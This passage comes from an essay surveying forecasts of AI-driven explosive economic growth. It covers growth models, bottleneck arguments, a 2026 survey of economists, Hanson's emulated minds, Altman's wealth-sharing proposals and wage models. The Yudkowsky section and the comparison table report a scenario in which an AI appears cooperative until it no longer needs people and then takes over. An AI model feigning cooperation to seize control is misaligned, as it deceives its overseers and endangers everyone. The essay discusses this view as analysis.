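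To estimate the strength of the loop properly, researchers would need figures that companies do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, what share of technical advances AI systems produce, and how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, to see which of the two limits progress. Since that would be expensive, they propose asking research managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

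Even good data might not give much warning of an explosion. Li and colleagues analysed how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell an explosion from steady growth. If progress consists of many small improvements, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time before the explosion still left, but if it consists of a few large ones, most of that time will have passed before the pattern is clear.

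## Whether faster AI progress would speed up the whole economy

AI companies could automate their own research while most of the economy went on as before. For world product to grow much faster, machines would also have to take over producing ordinary goods and services. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

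Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 per cent a year, a rate that doubles the economy every 2.6 years. The closest precedent in a large economy is China, which grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for four decades while catching up with richer countries.

### Why machine workers would make growth accelerate

Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any task a human worker can, at a lower cost. Firms could then use their output to build more workers, just as they now use it to build factories, and this would restore Kremer's loop of output, workers and ideas.

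An economy that doubles its machines and workers can build a second copy of every factory, so output doubles. If the extra workers also improve the designs, output more than doubles and growth accelerates, as in Roodman's example.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how much research has to contribute. In their simplest model, output is A × K^β. Here A is technology, K is the stock of machines, including machine workers, and β is the number of times output doubles when that stock doubles once. Growth accelerates if

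r + β > 1

where r is the return to research from the equations for AI software, now measured for technology in general. They take an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy. If β is 1, as the copied factories suggest, doubling all the inputs produces 1.32 doublings of output. If β is only 0.7, perhaps because land is fixed, the total is 1.02, which is barely enough.

An explosion in AI software requires r to be above 1 because the stock of chips is fixed. The whole economy can build more chips, factories and robots, so it can accelerate even though ideas are much harder to find in general than they seem to be in AI.

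Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument moderately strong, but they give some weight to other explanations of growth, such as those based on institutions. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, complains in its *Economics of AI* that the debate has relied too heavily on one model, in which only a shortage of researchers limits technology. His *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers spread out over a growing range of products. Having more researchers then doesn't make any one product improve faster, which could explain why growth has stayed steady while the number of researchers has risen.

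### How quickly the machine workforce could grow

Growth could also become explosive without any new technology, if machine workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At a savings rate of 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a Western country, the limit is about $15,000. To estimate the actual cost, they assumed that a brain performs 10^15 calculations per second and applied the computing prices of the time. This also gave about $15,000.

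The model's growth rate of 30 per cent a year depends heavily on the estimate that a machine worker costs $15,000. If workers were ten times as expensive, growth would be a fifth as fast, or about 6 per cent. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that machines wear out at much less than 30 per cent a year. If a fifth of all machines needed replacing every year, growth would be about 10 per cent. On the other hand, they hold the price of computing constant, although it has fallen for decades.

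Their third argument is that growth could surge temporarily. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33 per cent a year during that period, even if it later returned to its old pace.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson's 2021 estimate was lower, at more than 10 per cent. He gave a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth. Forecasters have since come to expect advanced AI much sooner. The median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The disagreement now depends more on whether such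 AI would cause explosive growth.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links computing power and algorithms to what AI can do, then to the tasks it automates, and finally to economic output. Higher output can pay for more computing, but the model includes the extra costs of expanding quickly. The growth rate it gives depends on its assumptions, which users can change in an online version.

### Robots that build robots

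Suppose robots can produce everything, including more robots. Trammell writes the growth rate of such an economy as s × A, where s is again the savings rate and A is now the number of robots that one robot can build in a year. If each robot can build one a year and the economy saves a fifth of its output, the number of robots grows by 20 per cent a year. Better technology raises A, which raises the growth rate.

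To show how large A might become, Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. He treats this as a lower bound on what technology could eventually achieve, because evolution may not have found the fastest design and robots could divide the work among specialised factories. He also cites Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who argue that robots under superintelligent direction would probably multiply at roughly this rate before natural resources ran short.

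| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| World product, 2000 to 2019 | 19 years |
| World product at Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years |
| Hanson's economy of machine workers | About a month |
| Robots that multiply as fast as Trammell's octopuses | About 20 days |
| Bacteria in ideal conditions | 10 minutes |

The biological examples are weak evidence about industry. Octopuses and bacteria find most of what they need in the water around them, and they grow this fast only while food lasts. A robot needs motors, chips and refined metals, so A depends on the output of every mine and factory in its supply chain. The examples show that very fast copying is physically possible, but the robot economy would have to produce its own inputs at the same pace.

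*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects faster research to lead to explosive industrial expansion. It argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If income per person rises by 2 per cent a year in a normal century, fitting that century's growth into ten years would mean a rise of 22 per cent a year. But progress would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

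### Tasks that hold back the rest

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known argument against explosive growth. They described an economy whose growth depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. In 2026, Charles Jones compared such tasks to weak links in a chain.

Farboodi and colleagues use the standard formula for combining tasks into total output. When the elasticity of substitution among tasks is 0.5, it reduces to

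1/Y = the average of 1/y over all tasks

where Y is total output and y is the output of each task. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so Y is also 1. Machines then increase the output of half the tasks tenfold. The average of 1/y falls to 0.55, and total output rises to 1.82. If the output of those tasks becomes unlimited, the average falls to 0.5 and total output reaches 2, the same limit as in the earlier example of machines and a fixed number of workers.

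The limit depends on the share of tasks that machines do and on the elasticity. The table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of the starting level, if machines do their tasks without limit and the output of all other tasks stays the same.

| Share of initial output from automated tasks | Elasticity of 0.25 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
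| 90 per cent | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99 per cent | 4.6 | 100 | 100 million |
| 100 per cent | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The limits are somewhat too strict, because workers who lose their tasks can move to the remaining ones. If machines take over half the tasks and all the workers move to the other half, twice as many people do each remaining task. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can then rise fourfold. If that happened over five years, output would grow by 32 per cent a year. Permanent bottlenecks limit how far output can rise but not necessarily how fast, so even an economy that has them could pass Davidson's threshold for a while.

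Davidson similarly concludes from the 2017 paper that automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth only temporarily, and that faster growth lasts only if automation keeps spreading. In the example above, where automated tasks become unlimited and workers move to the rest, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall by about an eighth every year to keep growth at 30 per cent.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article from October 2026, makes a simple version of the bottleneck argument. It estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity in them would raise total output by only 20 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between sectors is 0.5 and workers don't move between them, the gain falls to 11 per cent. But the article also assumes that AI will do little for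 care work, construction and hospitality, which is plausible for a chatbot but less so for the robots in Davidson's scenario.

Full automation removes the limit, because every essential task can then grow along with the stock of machines. Going from 99 to 100 per cent is therefore the most important change in the table, but it may also be the slowest. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, if the amount of capital stays fixed, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking, but each halving takes longer than the last. Machines could do these remaining tasks, but people still do them more cheaply.

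Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them, as in Davidson's example of a carer. If people spend most of their income on such services once everything else is cheap, the services limit measured growth even though a robot could do the same work. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this preference would be strong enough to limit growth, because critics who rely on it may underestimate how flexible the machines would be.

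### Resources, regulation and slow adoption

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the world does not have enough of the resources it currently uses to produce 30 times as much output. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would reach that level in 13 years. O'Neill and colleagues add that more efficient production may not help, because people tend to respond by producing and consuming more. They warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment.

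Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who argue from physical limits seldom estimate how much growth those limits would allow. This is fair, because even a ceiling at 30 times today's output would leave room for more than a decade of explosive growth. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that some bottleneck prevents growth of 30 per cent, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

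Governments could also slow growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this would generally take lasting worldwide coordination, because falling training costs would let more and more developers build advanced systems. Davidson argues that a single country that removed its bottlenecks would be enough to speed up growth. But a country with 1 per cent of world product, growing at 30 per cent a year while the rest grew at 3 per cent, would need about 20 years to match everyone else combined. It would also need a source of materials. Trammell thinks coordinated regulation and slow adoption could plausibly hold growth back for two or three decades.

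Economists often point to slow adoption. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 survey, some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Others mentioned the years needed to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. When Erdil and Besiroglu included delays of a few years between investment and new machines, their calculated growth fell only slightly. Those delays do not cover the time managers need to reorganise a firm, which was a large part of why electricity took so long to raise productivity.

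### What economists and AI company heads expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind that summary, reports forecasts of American economic growth from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

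Participants gave one forecast based on everything they believed, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
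|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI can do most work by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 per cent two decades later. The economists are uncertain, typically giving a range of 1 to 7 per cent. The AI experts' typical range is 2.3 to 9.3 per cent, and a few forecast growth well above 10 per cent.

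In 2021 Davidson could partly discount a similar result, because nobody had asked the experts in that earlier survey to consider advanced AI. They had all thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100. The 2026 survey described advanced AI in detail, and the forecasts were still far below 30 per cent. However, the rapid scenario allows for regulation and social norms to delay the use of AI. In that scenario AI also surpasses people at most tasks, not all of them, which makes a great difference in the bottleneck model.

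O'Neill and colleagues argue that high and low forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect human-level systems and most economists do not. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth among the experts in their sample concerned the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than how soon it would arrive. Their sample may not represent all economists, because few of the 4,866 experts they invited took part. Those who did were younger and less experienced than the economists invited. The researchers used weights to partly correct for this difference.

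Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, is the leading sceptic about near-term gains. Karger and colleagues report his 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 0.7 per cent in total over a decade. Acemoglu reasoned that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value or could not yet be automated reliably. Aghion and his fellow economist Simon Bunel took a similar approach, using estimates of the tasks GPT-4 could perform, but calculated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, up to nearly 20 times Acemoglu's figure.

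We can't learn much from these estimates about machines that can do every job. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low forecasts are based only on the abilities of recent models. Korinek does model an economy with human-level AI and, according to Karger and colleagues, finds that productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year.

The heads of AI companies give figures between these extremes. The Korea Times article reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that American growth will rise to between 10 and 15 per cent a year, and that Elon Musk expects more than 4 per cent in 2027. *AI's phony war?* reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expected far slower growth, of less than 2 per cent a year over the next decade. At Amodei's rates the economy would double every five to seven years, which would be unprecedented for a rich country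 but well short of Davidson's threshold. Both men run companies that raise money on the promise of AI, which is a reason to give their forecasts less weight.

### A test from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking instead at what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon save less, as in Hanson's savings model, so interest rates, after inflation, should rise. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, since savings would then be useless. In 2023 the three argued that the low rates then showed investors did not expect either outcome in the coming decades.

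Economists often write the relationship as

real interest rate = p + θg

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With p at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

The interest rate on a ten-year bond reflects expected growth over the whole decade. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2 to 30 per cent after five years, the ten-year rate would be about 13 percentage points higher than otherwise. If investors gave the jump only a 10 per cent chance, the rate would be about three-quarters of a point higher on the same assumptions. Bond prices can therefore show that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but the effect of a modest probability is hard to distinguish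 from the other things that move interest rates.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's reading of the ten-year rate in July 2026 was inconclusive, as it fits either a small chance of very fast growth or none. The interest-rate test also assumes that the people who set bond prices expect to share in the gains. Workers who expect machines to replace them may save more, which would push rates down.

### Why GDP might miss the change

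All these forecasts and tests measure how fast an economy is changing by the growth of its real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of its output adjusted for inflation. Trammell argues that technology could transform people's lives without making GDP grow much faster, or make GDP grow faster while leaving people worse off than they might have been.

The growth rate of real consumption, the main part of GDP in Trammell's argument, is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by their shares of spending. In his example, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the quantity of this music grows by only 1 per cent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a larger share of their money on music. When music accounts for half of spending, growth is 3 per cent, and when it accounts for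 nine-tenths, growth is 1.4 per cent. Measured growth has fallen even though people have as much food as before and music as well.

In Trammell's more extreme example, which resembles the market for books, every product becomes unlimited and free at some date, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* already have. By then, people have moved their spending to newer products, which are still scarce. Each product goes through its own singularity, but the economy's growth rate never changes.

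Real GDP would be a consistent measure of prosperity only if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same way at every level of income. But people want different things as they get richer, and correcting GDP for free software or unpaid housework wouldn't solve this problem. Trammell accepts that countries and decades with higher GDP are usually better to live in, but this doesn't mean that people should prefer the faster-growing of two possible futures.

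New products might slow measured growth after AI. Researchers would have more products to improve, so each might improve more slowly, and production of a new good is often hard to expand at first. If people spent most of their money on products that had only just appeared, GDP could grow at an ordinary pace even while machines created explosive growth in everything people make today. Measured growth could instead speed up if spending moved towards the goods whose output machines increase fastest.

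If machines automate everything, Trammell himself sees a 50% chance that growth would peak at between ten and a trillion times today's rate. He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or human attention, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Taking both into account, he thinks growth is equally likely to peak above or below ten times its present rate, which is close to Davidson's threshold.

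He suggests choosing a measure to suit the question. Energy use would measure how quickly civilisation is consuming physical resources, while interest rates combined with the value people place on staying alive would better measure how well off people are. His argument makes low GDP forecasts weaker evidence that little will change, but it can't explain all the caution in the 2026 survey. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 per cent today, so they seem to expect that the economy will still need most of its workers.

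## How the forecasters picture economic life afterwards

Forecasters who expect an economic break disagree about who would receive the extra output and whether people would survive. Hanson (2016) gives the most detailed picture in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that the first machines to match people are whole brain emulations, which he calls *ems*. He also supposes that engineers can copy ems and run them at different speeds, then applies standard economics, physics and psychology to that scenario.

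### From copied minds to subsistence wages

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson supposes the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Copying would also make training cheap, because a firm could train a few emulations intensively and then copy the best one.

Competition then pushes wages down. Suppose an emulated accountant costs $2,000 a year to run, including hardware, electricity and cooling, and can earn $60,000. Whoever makes another copy gains $58,000 a year, so people keep making copies until the pay falls close to $2,000. Human wages haven't fallen this way because raising a worker takes about 20 years and the economy has lately grown faster than the population. *The Age of Em* estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times an em's running costs, or $8,000 in this example, once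 copies of about 1,000 people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust a mind.

Hanson expects the number of ems to grow even faster than the economy. If wealth doubled every month and the number of ems every three weeks, then after a year there would be about 4,000 times as much wealth and 165,000 times as many ems. Wealth per em would fall to a fortieth of its starting level. The decline stops when pay barely covers the cost of existing. In 2008 Hanson thought such pay would be enough for the rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, an occasional spare part, a few watts of power and a network connection.

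Ems would be poor in the way most people were before industry, but they need not feel hunger, pain or illness, and their virtual surroundings could be splendid. They would work perhaps 12 hours a day, and few could afford children or an unlimited life. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by the end of it. Hanson calculates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although a spur's experience is lost.

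Investors would copy whichever minds worked best, so most pay would go to copies of about 1,000 people. If docile minds were the most productive, trillions of emulated minds might be copies of a few very docile humans.

Hanson thinks these results hardly depend on whether ems are free. He told Gizmodo that supply and demand determine the price of work but not who owns the worker, and that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. A minimum wage would disadvantage the places that adopted it and tempt businesses to run copies in secret.

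However, ownership of ems would greatly affect economic statistics. *The Age of Em* forecasts that wages will take a rising share of world income, because ems do almost all the work. If the law treated ems as property, statisticians would count the same payments as income from capital. Capital's share, one of Nordhaus's signals, could therefore rise or fall in the same economy, depending on the ems' legal status.

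### Fast minds in crowded cities

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, and Hanson expects a typical em to think 1,000 times as fast as a human. If the economy doubles every month, such an em experiences about 80 years between doublings, so what it learns when young stays useful for its whole career.

A fast mind needs a small body, because large limbs respond too slowly for it to control naturally. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed needs a body one or two millimetres tall. If each em took up 100 cubic centimetres, including its share of the surroundings, ten billion would fit into a million cubic metres, roughly the volume of the Empire State Building. Many ems would have no body and would work in virtual offices.

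An hour's journey would feel like six weeks to a typical em, so ems would mostly meet in virtual reality. Even there, signals take time to travel, so they would need to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to talk without noticeable delays. Ems would therefore crowd into a few cities. Cooling pipes might fill half the volume of these cities, and high rents would keep most humans out.

### Humans who live on property

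Hanson told MIT IDE that all humans would have to retire quickly, but that collectively they would be rich and soon get richer. Owners of land and businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Investments of $10,000 that doubled every month would become $41 million in a year. The human share of all wealth would still fall, because ems would accumulate wealth too.

Someone with no investments would get nothing from this growth. In 2008 Hanson conceded that some rich people might still want human servants and entertainers, whose wages could rise. But if machines could do every task, most people could not live on what they earned. Since future wages are most people's main asset today, many would depend on relatives, charity or the state, even if humans were collectively rich. Hanson advises people to diversify their assets away from wages.

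The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a 2016 Econlib post to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized" when they would enjoy a comfortable retirement. The word seems fair to me only if it refers to power.

 
In another post, Caplan called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence it would need.

The retirement might also be short. Hanson expects the new era to end after a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. His forecast of human comfort therefore covers a small part of a human life. He also says that instability in the em civilisation would limit how long slow minds, including humans, could expect to live.

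Hanson compares humans in this period with today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. In 2008 he argued that wars happen mainly between separate nations and ethnic groups, while tall and short people, who trade with and marry one another, never fight as groups. He concluded that robots well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. But the humans in his picture live far from the em cities and do almost no work, so they and the ems are more like two separate nations. *The Age of Em* recommends mixing em and human institutions, which would reduce this danger.

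### Abundance and ways to share it

Other forecasters also expect the price of labour to fall towards zero, but emphasise the benefit to buyers. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, asks readers to imagine housing, food, education and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. After 20 years, $13,500 would buy what almost $14 million buys now.

Altman proposed an American Equity Fund to share the gains. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment in dollars and shares. He valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed both would double in a decade and then lose 15 per cent because of the tax. The fund would then collect $3.4 trillion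 a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

This calculation does not depend on explosive economic growth, since share prices have doubled in an average decade over the past century. The payment was only slightly above the official American poverty line for a single person in 2021, so a comfortable life would require much lower prices or much faster growth. Land is an obstacle to lower prices. Robots might build a house for very little, but Altman himself expects land to become more valuable because its supply is fixed. His tax would return part of that increase only to American citizens.

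In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expects intelligence and energy to become extremely abundant in the 2030s. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and the robots would then run mines, lorries and factories to build more. As robots took over the construction of data centres, the price of machine intelligence would approach the price of electricity. Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 30,000 queries.

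In the later essay, Altman proposes solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This plan does not include an equity fund. Cheap access would help people as consumers but would not necessarily give them an income. For example, if everyone could hire an excellent AI lawyer for a few cents, nobody could make a living by hiring one out.

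OpenAI has since returned to the idea of shared ownership. In April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it proposed a national wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. The fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to American citizens.

Altman doesn't expect work to disappear. He thinks a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would consider many of today's jobs fake, and he expects future jobs to look just as fake to us. In his view, people would keep one advantage over machines, which is that people care what other people think and do. Hanson's human servants and entertainers would rely on the same advantage, but he doesn't expect it to support most people.

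Kurzweil bases his forecast more on falling prices. He argues that new technologies start out expensive and unreliable and end up cheap and good, as mobile phones did. He expects nanotechnology to lower the price of physical goods too, by assembling them from cheap materials. In a 2018 talk he also predicted a universal basic income in rich countries by the early 2030s, and worldwide by the end of that decade.

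Elon Musk told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that AI would eventually be able to do every job, and that people would have a "universal high income" rather than just a basic one. He suggested that AI would make people more equal because everyone would have access to it. Like Altman in his later plan, Musk explains how goods could become plentiful better than he explains who would pay the income.

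### Ordinary growth until a catastrophe

Yudkowsky expects that most people will never see an economic explosion. In a debate with Christiano in late 2021, he argued that growth could stay close to normal until an AI system killed everyone. In his view, regulation keeps new technology out of large parts of the economy, such as housing and medicine, so even very capable AI might add little to output. He also thinks the step from merely useful AI to AI that could take over might be short, like the step from chimpanzees to humans.

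In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI system that wanted to take over would have good reason to seem cooperative until it no longer needed people to run its power stations and factories. Production might then grow enormously, but for the machine's purposes. Christiano instead expected world output to double within four years before it first doubled within a single year. Four years of growth at about 19 per cent a year would be a clear warning of a kind that might not appear in the economic statistics in Yudkowsky's scenario.

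O'Neill and colleagues include human extinction among the five futures they chart for GDP per person, although that measure is undefined when there are no people. They also cite a survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as extinction at 10 per cent or more. That is serious concern, but far short of Yudkowsky's confidence that catastrophe is the default outcome.

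Vinge offered no comparable picture, because he thought strongly superhuman minds were beyond prediction, though ems would be only weakly superhuman in his terms.

### What separates the pictures

| Forecaster | Do minds multiply until resources run short? | Who owns the machines? | Does human property survive? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yes | Themselves or investors | Probably, as a shrinking share of wealth | Competing cities, firms and groups of copies |
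| Kurzweil | Intelligence keeps expanding | People merge with them | Yes | People merged with machines |
| Altman | No, they serve human demand | Companies, with citizens as part-owners in the 2021 plan | Yes, with a tax on it | People, if they solve alignment |
| Yudkowsky | The AI takes resources for its own goals | Nobody, after the takeover | No | The AI |

Hanson and Altman could agree on the price of an hour of machine work and still disagree about who benefits. If companies own every copy, competition pushes the price of its work down to its running cost, and human customers get cheap services. If the copies own themselves and make more copies whenever they can afford to, they spend their pay on their own upkeep, and more and more land and energy go to supporting machines. Altman's picture therefore depends on people keeping control over how many machines there are and what they are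 for, which Hanson thinks only strict worldwide enforcement could achieve.

Letting AI systems own property might also make human property safer. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems with property would have something to lose from a rebellion. If a group of them robbed humans, each would worry about being next, and others would stop working and investing. Companies would also have a commercial reason to solve alignment, because they would need to persuade their AI systems to hand over part of their wages to cover training costs. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 48), Assadi said he believed this was the best approach but had removed that claim from his essay because he didn't argue for it there.

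The argument is weakest if machines can easily agree on whose property to take. European settlers took land from native peoples while enforcing property rights strictly among themselves. A rule that protected all machines and no humans could be just as stable, and machines that no longer needed human work or investment would lose little by adopting it.

Hanson is relaxed about control, partly because of his experience with human organisations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his argument that large organisations are in effect superintelligences, and that competition keeps them tolerable. But organisations consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders, and who need a habitable planet. Competition among machines would protect people only if some of the machines had a reason to protect them. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson treats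 much of the fear of AI as "othering", the habit of distrusting unfamiliar groups.

Altman's forecast depends on people keeping control of AI, but he does not predict that they will. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman's essay tries to reassure readers when things will not be fine by default. Altman lists alignment as the first task, but most of his essay describes the world after someone has completed it.

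### Hanson's picture without emulated brains

*The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained that this gap determines how long the age of ems lasts. If ordinary AI needs another three centuries at today's pace, the economy will double 20 times before AI reaches human level. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take only ten months at one doubling a month, though a typical em would experience them as about 800 years. If ordinary AI reaches human level first, the age of ems as Hanson describes it never happens.

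In 2016 Hanson gave his book at least a 5 per cent chance of being a useful guide to the future. He later raised this to 80 per cent in another Overcoming Bias post, which seems to predate the rise of language models. He reasoned that human minds are losing jobs to software partly because they are stuck on biological hardware that barely improves. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could win many of those jobs back and keep them for a long time. He repeated his argument against Yudkowsky, calling it "pretty crazy" to think that a few insights might let one team build a machine better than all others at almost every mental task.

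In 2019, AI Impacts recorded Hanson's related belief that intelligence comes from many tools that are not fully general. Trained models are evidence against this, since a single model can now write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems. But several companies have models of similar ability, which fits his view that no lone team would break away from the rest. Hanson's offer to bet on his book does not help settle the matter, because the bet begins only when ems cost as little as the median human worker.

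Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) describes the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as one of the most uncertain in the book. Like Allen's complexity brake, this assumption may be true of brains and yet not have held back trained models.

In a post on Overcoming Bias after ChatGPT appeared, Hanson restated his forecast of a jump in growth, this time placing it within the next few centuries. Neither the forecast nor the first steps of his argument about wages require ems. A company can train a model once and run millions of copies, and competition can push the price of the copies' work towards the cost of running them. A reader of his earlier post commented that the exact mechanism was unlikely, but that its economics were useful for thinking about abundant language models.

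The later steps depend much more on ems being human. Hanson could predict long careers, close-knit groups of copies and a continuing interest in love and religion because ems would inherit human habits and could not be redesigned much. But companies replace trained models within months and can change how the models behave by training them further. A model's owner also need not pay it a wage, so the money would go to customers and shareholders unless the law gave it to the machines. If the law did, the machines' spending would be much harder to predict than an em's, and Vinge's doubts would apply again.

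## Wages, ownership and scarcity in economists' models

Hanson expects competition among copied minds to push wages down to what a copy costs to run. Economists who use ordinary growth models get a wider range of results, because machines affect wages in two opposite ways. When machines take over a task, the people who did it crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay there. But machines also produce more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as mass production raised the value of car designers' work.

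### Why wages may rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put both effects into one model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computing, a limit that rises exponentially.

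The table applies their formula to an economy with ten machines for every worker. In any task that machines can do, one machine does as much as one worker. The elasticity of substitution among tasks is 0.5, so the tasks mainly complement one another. The table gives output and wages as multiples of what a worker would produce with no machines.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
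|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70 per cent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80 per cent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90 per cent | 11 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91 per cent or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

In one model, wages rise until machines can do 70 per cent of tasks, and then fall by almost four-fifths while output keeps growing. Once machines can do 91 per cent, so many workers have moved into the remaining tasks that labour is no scarcer there than machines are elsewhere. A worker then earns the same as a machine, even though some tasks still need a person.

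Saving can delay the fall in wages. If the economy in the table doubled its stock of machines when they could do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage would rise from 1.2 to 3.9, because the tasks left to humans would again be scarce relative to the machines' output. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

They show how the race ends if machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year and never run out of tasks. With their parameters, wages eventually grow by 2 per cent a year if the percentage is 1, by 18 per cent a year if it is 9, and by 6 per cent if it is 15. At 18 or above, wages stop growing, because people cannot build machines fast enough to keep labour scarce. Between 9 and 18, workers get richer while their share of income goes to zero. (The paper says that the share goes to one in this range,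 but its own growth rates imply zero.)

These generous figures depend on very high saving. In the model, a machine produces half its own value each year, and households respond to such high returns by eventually saving 56 per cent of output. If they saved 20 per cent, as Western countries typically do, the new machines would only just replace those that wore out.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

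| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | Grow at nearly the same pace as output, about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
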